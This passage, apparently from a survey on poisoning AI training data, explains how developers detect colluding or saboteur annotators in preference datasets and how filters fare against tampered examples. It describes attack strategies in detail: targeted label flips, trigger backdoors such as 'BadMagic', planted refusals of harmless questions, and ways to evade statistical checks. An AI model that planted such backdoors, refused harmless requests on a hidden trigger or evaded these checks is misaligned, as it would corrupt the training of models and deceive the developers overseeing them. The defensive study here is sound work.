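Known-answer questions work much better when the developer can guess which subject will be targeted. Given five questions on ibuprofen, someone who lies about every ibuprofen pair would fail all five, while an honest annotator with a 5 percent error rate would fail three or more only about once in 900 times. A few questions on each subject the developer is worried about are therefore more useful than a long general test. They don't help with subjects the developer hasn't thought of, and annotators must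 not recognise them. Annotators who compare notes could spot repeated questions, so the developer should replace the questions regularly.

### Several annotators per item

A developer who doesn't know the answer can ask several people and take the majority answer. If five annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94.2 percent of the time. If two of the five collude and always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three honest annotators are, which happens 51.2 percent of the time ($0.8^3$).

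Colluders do this damage only if they work on the same items. If 20 out of 1,000 annotators are colluding and the developer assigns five annotators to each item at random, only about 0.4 percent of items will have two or more colluders. Random assignment is therefore a strong defence that takes little effort. But public sites where people choose what to vote on can't use it, and an attacker can overcome it by opening more accounts.

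Annotators may not be independent even if they aren't conspiring. If three of the five secretly paste each item into the same chatbot, which is right 80 percent of the time, their identical votes always form the majority. The majority's accuracy then falls from 94.2 to 80 percent, and the developer gets three separate opinions instead of five. The three would also do well on known-answer questions that the chatbot gets right. From the labels alone, they look much like one person running three accounts.

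Collecting five labels costs five times as much as one, and some developers have preferred to spend the money on more data. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement in their 2022 work on training with human feedback, and banned only a few who supplied very poor data. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth about as much as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. This approach is reasonable against careless workers but weaker against a saboteur, whose errors don't cancel out.

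### Agreement scores

Developers often summarise the quality of a dataset by how often annotators agree. Two annotators who both flip coins still agree half the time on a two-way choice, so the usual measures subtract the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

$A$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $C$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa calculates $C$ from how often each of the two annotators uses each label, while Krippendorff's alpha calculates it from the pooled labels of all annotators.

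When preference pairs are shown in random order, the chance agreement $C$ is about 0.5. Two independent annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time are both right on 64 percent of items and both wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. Their kappa is $(0.68 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.36$.

Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the annotators. If two people label answers as harmful or harmless and are each right 90 percent of the time, their kappa is 0.64 when half the answers are harmful. It drops to 0.25 when only 5 percent are, because both people say "harmless" most of the time and would often agree by chance. Passonneau and Carpenter give a value of −0.053 for this second case, but they use the 90 percent accuracy as if it were the rate of agreement. They are still right that a low score doesn't prove the labels are bad.

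A high kappa score, which measures agreement between annotators, doesn't prove that they are good. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two adversaries who always give the wrong answer agree perfectly. Kappa also doesn't show which annotator is wrong when two disagree, and people rarely report its uncertainty. Even if the developer knew all the true labels, an annotator who got 80 out of 100 right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere from 72 to 88 percent.

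### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A better approach estimates the true labels and the annotators' reliability together. Dawid and Skene developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for patient records, where doctors' notes may conflict and nobody knows the true answer.

Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each true label. It can therefore distinguish someone who misses harmful answers from someone who sees harm everywhere. If annotator $j$ gives item $i$ the label $y_{ij}$, the probability that the true label $z_i$ is $k$ follows from

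$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_j(k, y_{ij})$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_j(k, y)$ is the entry in annotator $j$'s confusion matrix for giving label $y$ when the true label is $k$. The sign $\propto$ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Multiplying the entries is correct only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true label.

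Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with three annotators, which translates easily to labels for harm. Suppose 20 percent of answers are harmful. Anna marks 75 percent of harmful answers as harmful, but also 40 percent of harmless ones. For Ben the figures are 65 and 30 percent, and for Carla 90 and 20. Anna and Ben call an answer harmful and Carla calls it harmless. The calculation gives

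- harmful: $0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975$
- harmless: $0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.8 = 0.0768$

After scaling, the answer has an 11 percent chance of being harmful, despite the 2–1 vote. Even if half of all answers were harmful, the chance would be only 34 percent, because Anna and Ben raise so many false alarms.

In practice, the developer knows neither the confusion matrices nor the true labels. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess at the labels, commonly the majority vote. According to Toloka's documentation for its *DawidSkene* software, the method then estimates the annotators' confusion matrices from the current labels and re-estimates the labels from those matrices. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

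The two colluders in the earlier example show how powerful this can be. Suppose the same five people label a large number of preference pairs and the two colluders always vote wrong. In a simplified version that picks the likelier label in each round, the estimates develop as follows:

| Round | Estimated accuracy of the honest three | Estimated accuracy of the colluders | Labels that are right |
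|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | – | 51.2% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 48.8% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 10.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 80.8% | 0.8% | 100% |

At first the colluders seem only slightly worse than chance, but that is enough for the method to discount their votes. The labels then improve, which makes the colluders' errors clearer. Eventually the method treats their votes as reliable evidence for the opposite answer, because always giving the wrong answer to a two-way choice is as informative as always giving the right one. Its final labels are more accurate than those from an ordinary vote among five honest annotators.

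A sensible attacker would therefore lie less often. If the colluders vote honestly on 98 percent of pairs and vote wrongly only on a target topic, their overall accuracy is 78.4 percent, compared with 80 percent for everyone else. The method then gives their votes almost full weight. On the target topic, its result is right 51.2 percent of the time, the same as with a simple majority vote.

Running the method separately on each topic would expose malicious annotators again, provided the developer picks the right topic and each annotator has labelled enough of it. If all five people labelled the same 150 ibuprofen pairs, the first-round gap between 71 and 49 percent would be hard to miss, but with ten pairs it could easily be luck. Splitting a dataset into hundreds of topics would also make some honest annotators look very bad on one topic by chance.

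Dawid and Skene's method handles copied labels poorly. In the chatbot example, the three annotators who share a chatbot always form the majority, so the method would rate them as perfect and leave the labels at 80 percent accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter also warn that the method fails when too many annotators are adversarial, which a later section covers.

### Methods built for adversaries

Later researchers tried not to assume that every annotator fits the same statistical model. Jagabathula and colleagues assume only that honest annotators are the majority and follow some common pattern, and they look for outliers. They propose two ways to score each annotator, both based on items where annotators disagree.

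The soft penalty divides one point equally among everyone who chose the first label and another point among everyone who chose the second. If four people choose A and one chooses B, each of the four receives a quarter of a point and the dissenter receives a whole point. An annotator's score is their average over all the items they label. Among five annotators, one who always lies would average 0.67 points, and the four honest ones, each right 80 percent of the time, would average about 0.33. But two liars who vote together split the penalty and average 0.41, against 0.39 for the three honest annotators, so the score barely separates the two groups.

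For each disputed item, the hard penalty gives one whole point to one person on each side. It spreads these points as evenly as possible and adds up each person's total. Suppose two colluders vote wrong on the same 100 items, and three perfectly reliable workers, different for each item, vote correctly. The colluders share 100 points, 50 each. The other 100 points are spread over 300 honest workers, so none of them gets more than one. The soft penalty would still give 0.5 to a colluder and 0.33 to an honest worker. The hard penalty is therefore better at finding a small group that attacks many items, but a group with many accounts can spread its points too.

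Removing up to ten workers with these methods improved the accuracy of the final labels by an average of 9.8 percent across five real crowdsourcing datasets and six ways of combining labels. Jagabathula and colleagues take this as evidence that the removed workers didn't follow the usual statistical models, but the improvement doesn't show that those workers were malicious.

They also prove that if honest workers never make mistakes, $k$ sophisticated adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from $k$ honest workers. The simplest case is an item labelled by two honest people and two colluders who vote the other way. If the colluders arrange all their disagreements this way, swapping the names of the two groups leaves the data looking the same, so no calculation on the labels can identify the colluders more reliably than a coin toss.

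Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, start from the agreement between each two annotators. Give each annotator a skill $s = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is their accuracy on two-way choices. Skill is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who flips coins and −1 for someone who always lies. If errors are independent and the true labels are evenly split, the chance-corrected agreement between annotators $i$ and $j$ is simply

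$$X_{ij} = s_i s_j$$

An annotator with 80 percent accuracy has a skill of 0.6, and $0.6 \times 0.6$ gives the kappa of 0.36 calculated above. A table built by multiplying one number per row by one number per column has rank one, hence the name. Many entries will be missing because most pairs of annotators have no labeled items in common.

Their method fills in the table and estimates the skills by alternating between rows and columns. For each of an annotator's colleagues, it estimates the annotator's skill by dividing the pair's chance-corrected agreement by the colleague's own estimated skill. It then drops the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest estimates, where $F$ is the largest number of adversaries the developer expects among any one person's colleagues. Suppose five honest colleagues each give an estimate of 0.6 and two adversarial ones give 0 and 1.5. With $F = 2$, the three remaining estimates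 are all 0.6. The method first ignores whether skills are positive or negative, and works out the signs at the end.

The developer has to choose $F$ without knowing how many adversaries there are. Ma and Olshevsky prove that the method finds the honest annotators' skills if and only if the network of shared items is dense enough for that $F$. When the developer assigns work at random, the tolerable share of adversaries shrinks very slowly as the workforce grows. Even with 10 billion workers, the tolerable share is still about 16 percent by their formula.

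In experiments, the method had the lowest error on 16 of 17 real datasets, and on some large ones it tolerated around half the workers being corrupt. The researchers added the corrupt workers, so the results measure resistance to simulated strategies. Without adversaries, other methods sometimes did better. The most damaging strategy was to give the right answer less than half the time, coordinate closely, and label items in common with as many other workers as possible.

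*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) allows for almost half the workers to be adversaries, including ones who collude perfectly. Ma and Olshevsky note that this guarantee requires most workers to label most items, which is unrealistic for a large preference dataset.

These guarantees concern how accurately the method estimates honest workers' reliability. Someone who lies about a single topic still has a good overall record, and the labels on that topic can be wrong even if the method never mistakes an honest worker for a liar. As with Dawid and Skene's method, the developer would have to examine each topic separately.

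### Why honest disagreement looks like sabotage

Most of these methods were designed for questions with a true answer. For subjective items, Jagabathula and colleagues treat the majority opinion as the truth, so anyone in the minority counts as unreliable by definition. An annotator who dislikes medical warnings and always prefers the shorter answer about ibuprofen may produce the same labels as one paid by an attacker to get the warnings removed. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening can't reliably identify flipped labels, because a label that looks flipped may reflect an unusual but sincere preference.

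Liu, Wang and colleagues show that comparing annotators with an expert doesn't solve the problem. If 90 percent of people would choose answer A and the expert is also 90 percent likely to choose it, a diligent annotator agrees with the expert 82 percent of the time, while someone guessing at random agrees 50 percent of the time. If the choice is closer and both figures are 60 percent, the diligent annotator agrees 52 percent of the time, and telling that apart from guessing would take thousands of items.

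On three of the four datasets studied, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to judge reliably how careful that person is, even under generous assumptions. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling. The fourth dataset, in which most pairs had a clear winner, would require far fewer checks.

They suggest repeating some items instead and checking whether people give the same answer twice. Let $\eta$ be the share of items an annotator considers carefully and $\delta/2$ the chance that a careful person changes their mind. Then

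$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1 - \delta)}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a person who is always careful repeats their answer 95 percent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items does so 86 percent of the time. The check's great advantage is that it doesn't penalise unusual opinions. But Liu, Wang and colleagues designed it for tired or careless people, and they state that they don't assume bad intent. A saboteur with a fixed rule, such as always preferring the answer that names a certain brand, will be perfectly consistent.

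Inconsistent answers don't always come from laziness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no settled opinion about the value judgements in alignment data and make one up on the spot. In two datasets, they found that this inconsistency leaned in particular directions. For 18.6 percent of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. A developer who removes inconsistent annotators to stop an attacker may therefore change the model more than the attacker would have. A later section examines this risk.

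Working conditions could also produce false alarms. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that they can systematically affect annotators' judgement, a hypothesis the paper proposes to test. If it is right, exhausted annotators on the same shift might all begin to favour the same kind of answer at the same time, much as colluding accounts would.

No single check separates these cases, but a combination can narrow them down:

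| | Repeated pairs | Across topics | Across accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless annotator | Answers often change | Errors appear everywhere | No particular link |
| Honest dissenter | Answers mostly stay the same | Choices follow a general view | Like-minded people agree without contact |
| Group under strain | Answers may change with the conditions | Errors follow the shift or contractor | Accounts share an employer |
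| Saboteur | Answers stay the same | Odd choices cluster on a target | Accounts may share timing, devices or payment details |

Judging by the table, the second column is probably the most useful for telling a saboteur from a dissenter. The developer can ask an annotator for the reason behind a choice and then test whether it predicts other choices. Someone who finds the ibuprofen warning patronising should also prefer answers without warnings about other drugs. If the annotator seems to favour a brand, the developer can show the same pair again later with the brand names exchanged. An annotator who honestly preferred the clearer answer will choose it again, whereas one paid to favour the brand will switch to the other answer. Written reasons alone are weak evidence, because a chatbot can supply a plausible one for any choice.

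Patterns across accounts help most when they include more than labels. If 27 percent of people sincerely prefer the answer without the warning, three randomly chosen annotators will all pick it about 2 percent of the time. If three accounts do this on ten pairs in a row, they are clearly not a random sample, but they could belong to people who share a view of medicine. That explanation is much less likely if the accounts were also registered within the same hour and are paid into the same bank account.

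### Paying for truthful labels

Developers can also give annotators a financial reason to be honest. Liu, Cai and colleagues study a contract that pays annotators a basic wage, plus a bonus if they pass a test on questions with known answers. Annotators who are confident of passing reduce their effort until they are only just good enough, so lengthening the test helps the company less than ordinary statistics would suggest. The company's loss from not being able to observe effort directly shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of test questions. Going from 50 questions to 200 cuts this loss by a little more than half.

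Liu, Wang and colleagues find that pay which rises steadily with measured quality works better. The loss then falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks. Both results assume that annotators care about their wages and dislike effort. An attacker can defeat the contract by paying annotators more than the bonus, and an annotator who lies about an untested topic can still collect the bonus.

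Other researchers have designed rules for combining ratings from annotators who care about the result. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their opinion. Suppose five people rate an answer 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own. The average is 60. If the person who believes 80 reports 100 instead, the average rises to 64, which is closer to what they want. The median, or middle score, stays at 60, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

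The median's drawback is that it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the person who gave 40 is a pharmacist who realises the answer is dangerous and lowers their rating to 0, the median stays at 60. A developer who wants to use expert warnings would have to give experts' ratings extra weight, which makes their accounts more attractive to an attacker.

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a different approach by Hao and Duan, who also consider annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the result towards their own interests. Hao and Duan's system tries to learn, over repeated rounds, which annotator is the most accurate. It may rely on the wrong people while it builds a history with each annotator, and it offers little protection against accounts that an attacker opens for a single job.

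Getting annotators to report truthfully doesn't keep saboteurs out, because a person who really wants the model to recommend unsafe doses can state that preference truthfully. The median does limit their influence. If a saboteur takes the place of the person who gave 80 and reports 0, the median falls from 60 to 50, the next honest score down, and no other false score can lower it further. With a second account in place of the person who gave 70, the saboteur can lower it to 40. The protection therefore depends on each person having only one account, which the developer can't verify from the ratings.

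## Can tampered examples be filtered out?

Filters can find tampered examples that repeat an unusual phrase, and they catch many that are clearly mislabeled. They work poorly when each tampered example looks ordinary on its own. In several published tests, filters did no better than removing data at random, sometimes even against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

Every filter gives each example a score and removes the most suspicious ones. The score can come from the text, from a model's internal representation of it, from how hard the example is for the model to learn, or from a comparison with examples that someone has already checked. A filter works only if tampering changes an example's score more than ordinary differences between untampered examples do.

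### Counting words

The filter that needs the least computation compares how often a phrase appears in two parts of the data, such as preferred and rejected answers, and looks for differences too large to be chance. For example, mentioning the painkiller brand from earlier has nothing to do with an answer's quality. If 2,000 pairs mention it in only one of the two answers, then without tampering the answer with the brand should win about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 22. An attacker who flips the labels on 100 pairs where that answer lost raises the count to 1,100, which is 4.5 standard deviations too high. Among 50,000 phrases that don't affect quality, chance would produce a gap that large less than once on average, so the brand would stand out.

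Some phrases that nobody planted would stand out too. Annotators have good reasons to prefer answers with the words "ask a pharmacist", so somebody has to read the list and decide which differences make sense.

The method depends on tampered examples sharing exact wording, as examples with a fixed trigger do. The out-of-place triggers that tended to work best for Fu and colleagues would be the easiest to find. But an attacker who flips labels to discourage medical warnings in general would probably go undetected, because warnings come in hundreds of wordings.

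### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can rate each example against written criteria. This should catch crude errors, such as a label that ranks gibberish above a correct answer, but it can only find tampering that makes an individual example look bad.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested a judge on tampered examples that each look fine on their own. In their scenario, users contribute maths questions and answers for fine-tuning, and an attacker wants the trained model to reveal other people's questions. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones. The judge assessed whether each example fitted the task, answered the request, and respected safety and privacy.

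The judge flagged 4.1 percent of the poisoned examples. Only 1.7 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which implies that it also flagged roughly 230 benign examples, or 4.6 percent of all the benign ones. Selecting the same number of examples at random would have caught slightly more of the poisoned ones. Each poisoned example was a sensible exchange about maths that gave a judge nothing to object to, although Furukawa and Oprea hadn't designed the poison to fool one.

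Content filters work much better when the attacker is trying to produce content that the filter already flags. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data for image generators so that certain prompts produced a planted feature, such as blood in pictures of accidents or baldness in pictures of chief executives. When they ran the finished models' pictures through Q16, a filter for inappropriate images, it stopped 149 of the 159 pictures with blood but also rejected 43 pictures without blood.

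For the other five features, neither Q16 nor a second filter reduced the share of affected pictures by more than 2.73 percentage points. These filters check a model's output, but a judge that reads training data would also miss a feature like baldness, because it isn't offensive. Phantom Transfer, which a later section covers, is a much more extreme case of this problem.

### Looking for outliers

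An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text or picture, with similar items getting similar numbers. Anomaly detectors learn what the embeddings in a dataset normally look like and flag those furthest from normal. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (x - \mu)}$$

Here $x$ is an example's embedding, $\mu$ is the average embedding, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. A gap of 10 units counts for much more in a direction where honest examples rarely differ by more than 1 than in one where they often differ by 10. Another detector, isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random points and flags examples that are separated from the rest after only a few splits. Both methods assume that tampered examples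 are unusual.

Furukawa and Oprea tried three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, the responses, and both together. They set each one to flag 2 percent of the examples, the true share of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know. The best was CVDD (context vector data description), which learns a set of vectors that describe normal text. Applied to the responses, it caught 38.8 percent of the poison, and 36.9 percent of what it flagged was poisoned. Its F1 score, an average of those two figures weighted towards the lower one, was 0.378. Applied to the instructions, it caught none of the poison.

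Furukawa and Oprea write that most configurations found no poison, but their table shows this for only five out of ten, counting the judge. Even the best configuration would probably not have stopped the attack, because it left about 60 poisoned examples in the data. With only 50, the open model Qwen2.5 14B reproduced 8.84 percent of the training questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38 percent without poisoning.

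Counting repeated instructions would probably have been a simpler and more effective check than running a detector. A detector called DATE caught 40 percent of the poisoned instructions, but only 2 percent of the instructions it flagged were poisoned. It can't have flagged many more than 100, so it must have caught two out of five. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before they ran the detectors, so the 100 poisoned examples apparently shared just five different instructions. The same arithmetic implies that the benign instructions were nearly all different, in which case the repeated ones would have stood out before any detector ran. An attacker who expected this check could reword the instructions.

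Duan and colleagues designed their tampering to survive inspection, which makes it a harder test. They altered the preferred pictures too slightly for people to notice, but enough for an image-recognition model to represent them like pictures with the planted feature. Three annotators looked at each of 120 such pairs. By majority vote, they preferred the altered picture in 92 percent of the pairs and found something odd in fewer than 1 percent. The attacker therefore didn't need to falsify any labels.

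The table shows the results for six detectors. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random tampered pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, preferred picture | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation forest, preferred picture | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
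| Mahalanobis distance, difference between pictures | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, difference between pictures | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward for the preferred picture | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Small or negative reward gap within the pair | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The last two detectors used a reward model that Duan and colleagues had trained on clean pairs, an advantage that a real defender may not have. They still caught at most 8.6 percent of the tampered pairs at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, where guessing would catch 5 percent. The best figure, 23.8 percent, may be too high because the tampered pictures came from one image generator and the clean ones from 18, so the detector may partly have recognised the generator. Isolation forest did worse than guessing, which means it rated the altered pictures as more typical than the clean ones.

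### Looking for what tampered examples have in common

Tampered examples that look normal individually may still share a pattern that a filter can detect by comparing them. Activation clustering looks for this pattern in a trained network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an example. For each class, such as pictures labeled "cat", it divides the activations into two clusters and flags the smaller one. It assumes that the network processes tampered examples differently from honest ones with the same label, and that the tampered examples are in the minority.

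Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested activation clustering on four backdoors in image classifiers. It cut the attack success rate of one, called Narcissus, from 91 to 4 percent, but changed the rates of the other three by less than one percentage point. Narcissus uses a trigger tuned to push the network strongly towards one class, which may be why its pictures formed their own cluster. Preference data has no such classes, so a developer would first have to group the pairs another way, such as by subject.

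Spectral signatures don't require the tampered examples to form a neat cluster. The method starts with a representation $h_i$ of each example, usually its activations, and subtracts the average representation $\bar h$. It then finds the direction $v$ in which the centred representations vary most, known as the top singular direction. Each example's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

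$$s_i = \big( (h_i - \bar h) \cdot v \big)^2$$

The filter removes the examples with the highest scores. Suppose 5 percent of the examples are tampered, tampering moves their representations 6 units in one direction, and clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance in the direction of the tampering is then $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 6^2 \approx 2.7$, more than in any other, so $v$ points in that direction. Tampered examples score about 33 on average, and clean ones about 1.1.

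Filtering gets much harder when tampering is rare and honest data is varied. Suppose only 0.3 percent of the examples are tampered, and honest answers have a variance of 4 in one direction because some are long and some short. Tampering would then have to move the representations about 32 units before $v$ turned towards it. With a smaller shift, the filter would remove the longest and shortest answers. A refinement called SPECTRE addresses this by estimating the normal variation with a method that resists distortion by outliers, then rescaling the data so that this variation is equal in every direction.

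Wu and colleagues tried spectral signatures on preference data. In their study, flipping 0.3 percent of the labels, about 90 in 30,000 pairs, was enough to make the reward model rate the worst answer in the dataset above the others, or the best one below them. They joined the embeddings of the two answers in each pair, with the preferred answer first, and removed the outliers, but the attack stayed almost fully effective.

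The attack also survived a training-loss filter and ALIBI, a method that changes how the model learns from labels. A fourth defence, Meta-Sift, was not tested because it would have taken too much computation, and the language-model experiment was run only once. The attack had no features meant to hide it, but a flip only swaps the order of two ordinary embeddings, so a spectral filter has little to detect.

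Activations reveal far more when the trigger is a visible phrase. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained a small classifier on the activations of Llama 2 7B to recognise prompts that set off planted behaviour. The classifier was right at least 98 percent of the time for two triggers, "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI". Its training examples had included "BadMagic", so the result for that trigger doesn't show whether it can recognise an unfamiliar one.

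The classifier did far worse on a model that had learned to refuse harmless questions about the Democratic Party, with reported accuracy between 5 and 13 percent. These figures are probably detection rates, since half the test prompts were benign and a classifier that flagged nothing would have been right half the time. The only planted refusals in the classifier's training examples were about men, not the Democratic Party. The classifier checks prompts while a model is in use, not training data, but a data filter trained on known attacks could fail on new subjects in the same way.

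### Removing what the model finds hard to learn

A wrong label usually contradicts the rest of the data, so a model tends to learn it late. A training-loss filter trains a model briefly, measures its loss on every example and removes those with the highest loss. In the DPO example at the start, the ibuprofen pair had a loss of 0.47 with the correct label and 0.97 with the reversed one. At a scaled margin of 3, the losses would be 0.05 and 3.05, which are much easier to tell apart.

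The timing of the measurement matters a great deal. Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on data with 100 wrongly labelled examples, which taught it to treat a trigger phrase such as "James Bond" as a sign of positive text. They measured how much data the filter had to discard to remove half of the poison:

| When they measured the loss | Share of training data discarded |
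|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two passes through the data | 6.3% |
| After six passes | 53.2% |

After six passes the model had learned the poisoned examples just as well as the honest ones, so the filter did slightly worse than random removal. Retraining on the data left after the 6.3 percent cut lowered the backdoor's success rate from 92.8 percent without a filter to 35.2 percent. It also reduced ordinary accuracy by three percentage points.

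This is the clearest success against crude label errors, but the attack made filtering easier because the labels were plainly wrong and nobody had picked the poisoned examples to be easy to learn. Wan and colleagues also built a version with correct labels, choosing examples with a high loss on a simpler model. An attacker who expected a loss filter would choose examples with a low loss instead.

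Al Mamun and colleagues later reported that the filter failed against their refusal attack. They fine-tuned Llama 7B on 10,000 examples, of which 1 percent were poisoned, and discarded the half with the highest loss. That removed 48 percent of the poisoned examples, no better than chance. They suggest that the poisoned examples never have an especially high loss because the model has already learned to refuse harmful requests.

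The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't support it, because the loss was measured after six passes. Wan and colleagues had already found that the filter is useless after that many passes, even against plainly wrong labels. Repeating the test after two passes would show whether planted refusals are harder to catch.

The loss filter in the reward-model study made no significant difference, even with an unrealistic advantage. Wu and colleagues gave it the number of labels the attacker could flip, and it removed one and a half times as many pairs. They consider the dataset's many identical answers a main reason why so few flips are enough for the attack to work. These repeats probably also made the filter less effective. If an attacker flips most of the labels on a set of near-identical answers, the flipped pairs are consistent with each other, and the model soon learns them as easily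 as correctly labeled ones.

### Inspecting what a reward model responds to

A reward model gives an answer a single number, which doesn't reveal what the model liked or disliked. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look inside with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the reward model's activations from a small number of active features. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as discriminatory content. Shi and colleagues looked for features that reacted differently to preferred and rejected answers in safety data. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how closely the top features related to safety, and they kept 32 of the 16,384. Each preference pair then gets the score

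$$s = \frac{\Phi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Phi(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

where $\Phi(y)$ adds up the activity of the features linked to safe behaviour and subtracts that of the features linked to unsafe behaviour, and $|y|$ is the length of the text. A low score means that the preferred answer looks less safe than the rejected one.

Removing the lowest-scoring 4 percent of about 102,000 pairs raised a 1-billion-parameter reward model's result on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 94.2, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Choosing which pairs to remove by the reward model's own scores worked about as well as choosing at random. Removing up to 10 percent brought no further gain, perhaps because the filter began discarding rare but useful pairs.

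Nobody had tampered with these datasets, so the gains came from removing ordinary mistakes and disagreements. Shi and colleagues did not test the filter on tampered pairs, but their formula suggests when it would work, because reversing a label swaps the two terms and so changes the sign of the score. In a separate experiment, they flipped the labels of the 5 percent of pairs with the highest scores. This cut the smaller model's safety result to 71.8, while flipping a random 5 percent did not lower it.

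The chosen pairs would have some of the lowest scores after the flip, so the filter should remove them first. This assumes that the defender found the features with a reward model that the flips hadn't distorted, and that the attacker is targeting safety. Someone flipping labels to favour a painkiller brand might leave those 32 features untouched.

### Comparing with verified examples

A trusted set gives a filter examples to compare against that the attacker hasn't altered. Most such filters use only clean examples and flag whatever differs from them. Han and colleagues list several that need between 100 verified pictures and a fifth of the training set. Checking so many is expensive, and inspectors make mistakes. Han and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of the pictures that an attacker had altered without changing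 the label. One poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean ones made one filter perform worse than guessing.

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, also uses examples that experts have confirmed as poisoned, and it needs far fewer in total. It gives each unchecked example $i$ the score

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau c_{ij}} \, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau c_{ij}}}$$

$G$ is the verified set, and $g_j$ is 1 if example $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The similarity $c_{ij}$ between examples $i$ and $j$ is at most 1, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate the score. SAGE removes an example if its score is at least 0.5.

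Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and the verified set has 2 poisoned and 20 clean pictures. A picture with a similarity of 0.9 to the poisoned ones and 0.3 to the clean ones scores 0.98, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the clean ones were 0.7, it would score 0.42 and stay. Han and colleagues compute these similarities using features from a network they trained on a separate collection of pictures, so SAGE doesn't have to learn anything from the 22 examples.

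The first tests of SAGE used three attacks that have no trigger and aim to get one particular picture misclassified. The training set had 50,000 pictures in ten classes, 500 of them poisoned, and the verified set had two clean pictures from each class and two poisoned ones. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 in every setting and removed between 769 and 995 pictures in total. The attacks succeeded in 15 to 100 percent of trials before filtering and in at most 5 percent afterwards.

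A filter called EPIC, which uses no verified examples, sometimes matched that success rate but discarded far more pictures. In one setting it discarded about 20,000 pictures and caught only about 60 of the poisoned ones, while discarding the same number at random would have caught about 200.

SAGE left more of the backdoors working but was much more consistent than activation clustering or SPECTRE. The table gives each backdoor's success rate after filtering.

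| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Han and colleagues also tested FLARE, another filter that needs no verified examples, and it held the success rates of all four backdoors to between 5 and 10 percent. But classifiers trained on the remaining data got only 46 to 55 percent of ordinary pictures right, compared with 93 to 95 percent after filtering with SAGE.

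All of these attacks keep the labels correct and are designed to get past a human inspector, but none targets SAGE itself. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to make poisoned pictures resemble the verified clean ones, but argue that training the feature network on separate data makes this harder.

SAGE's results also depend on how well the verified set covers the data. On a second dataset, with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poison, although this still cut the attack's success from 30 to 10 percent. When Han and colleagues picked the verified examples at random instead of evenly across classes, SAGE discarded roughly eight to ten times as many clean pictures.

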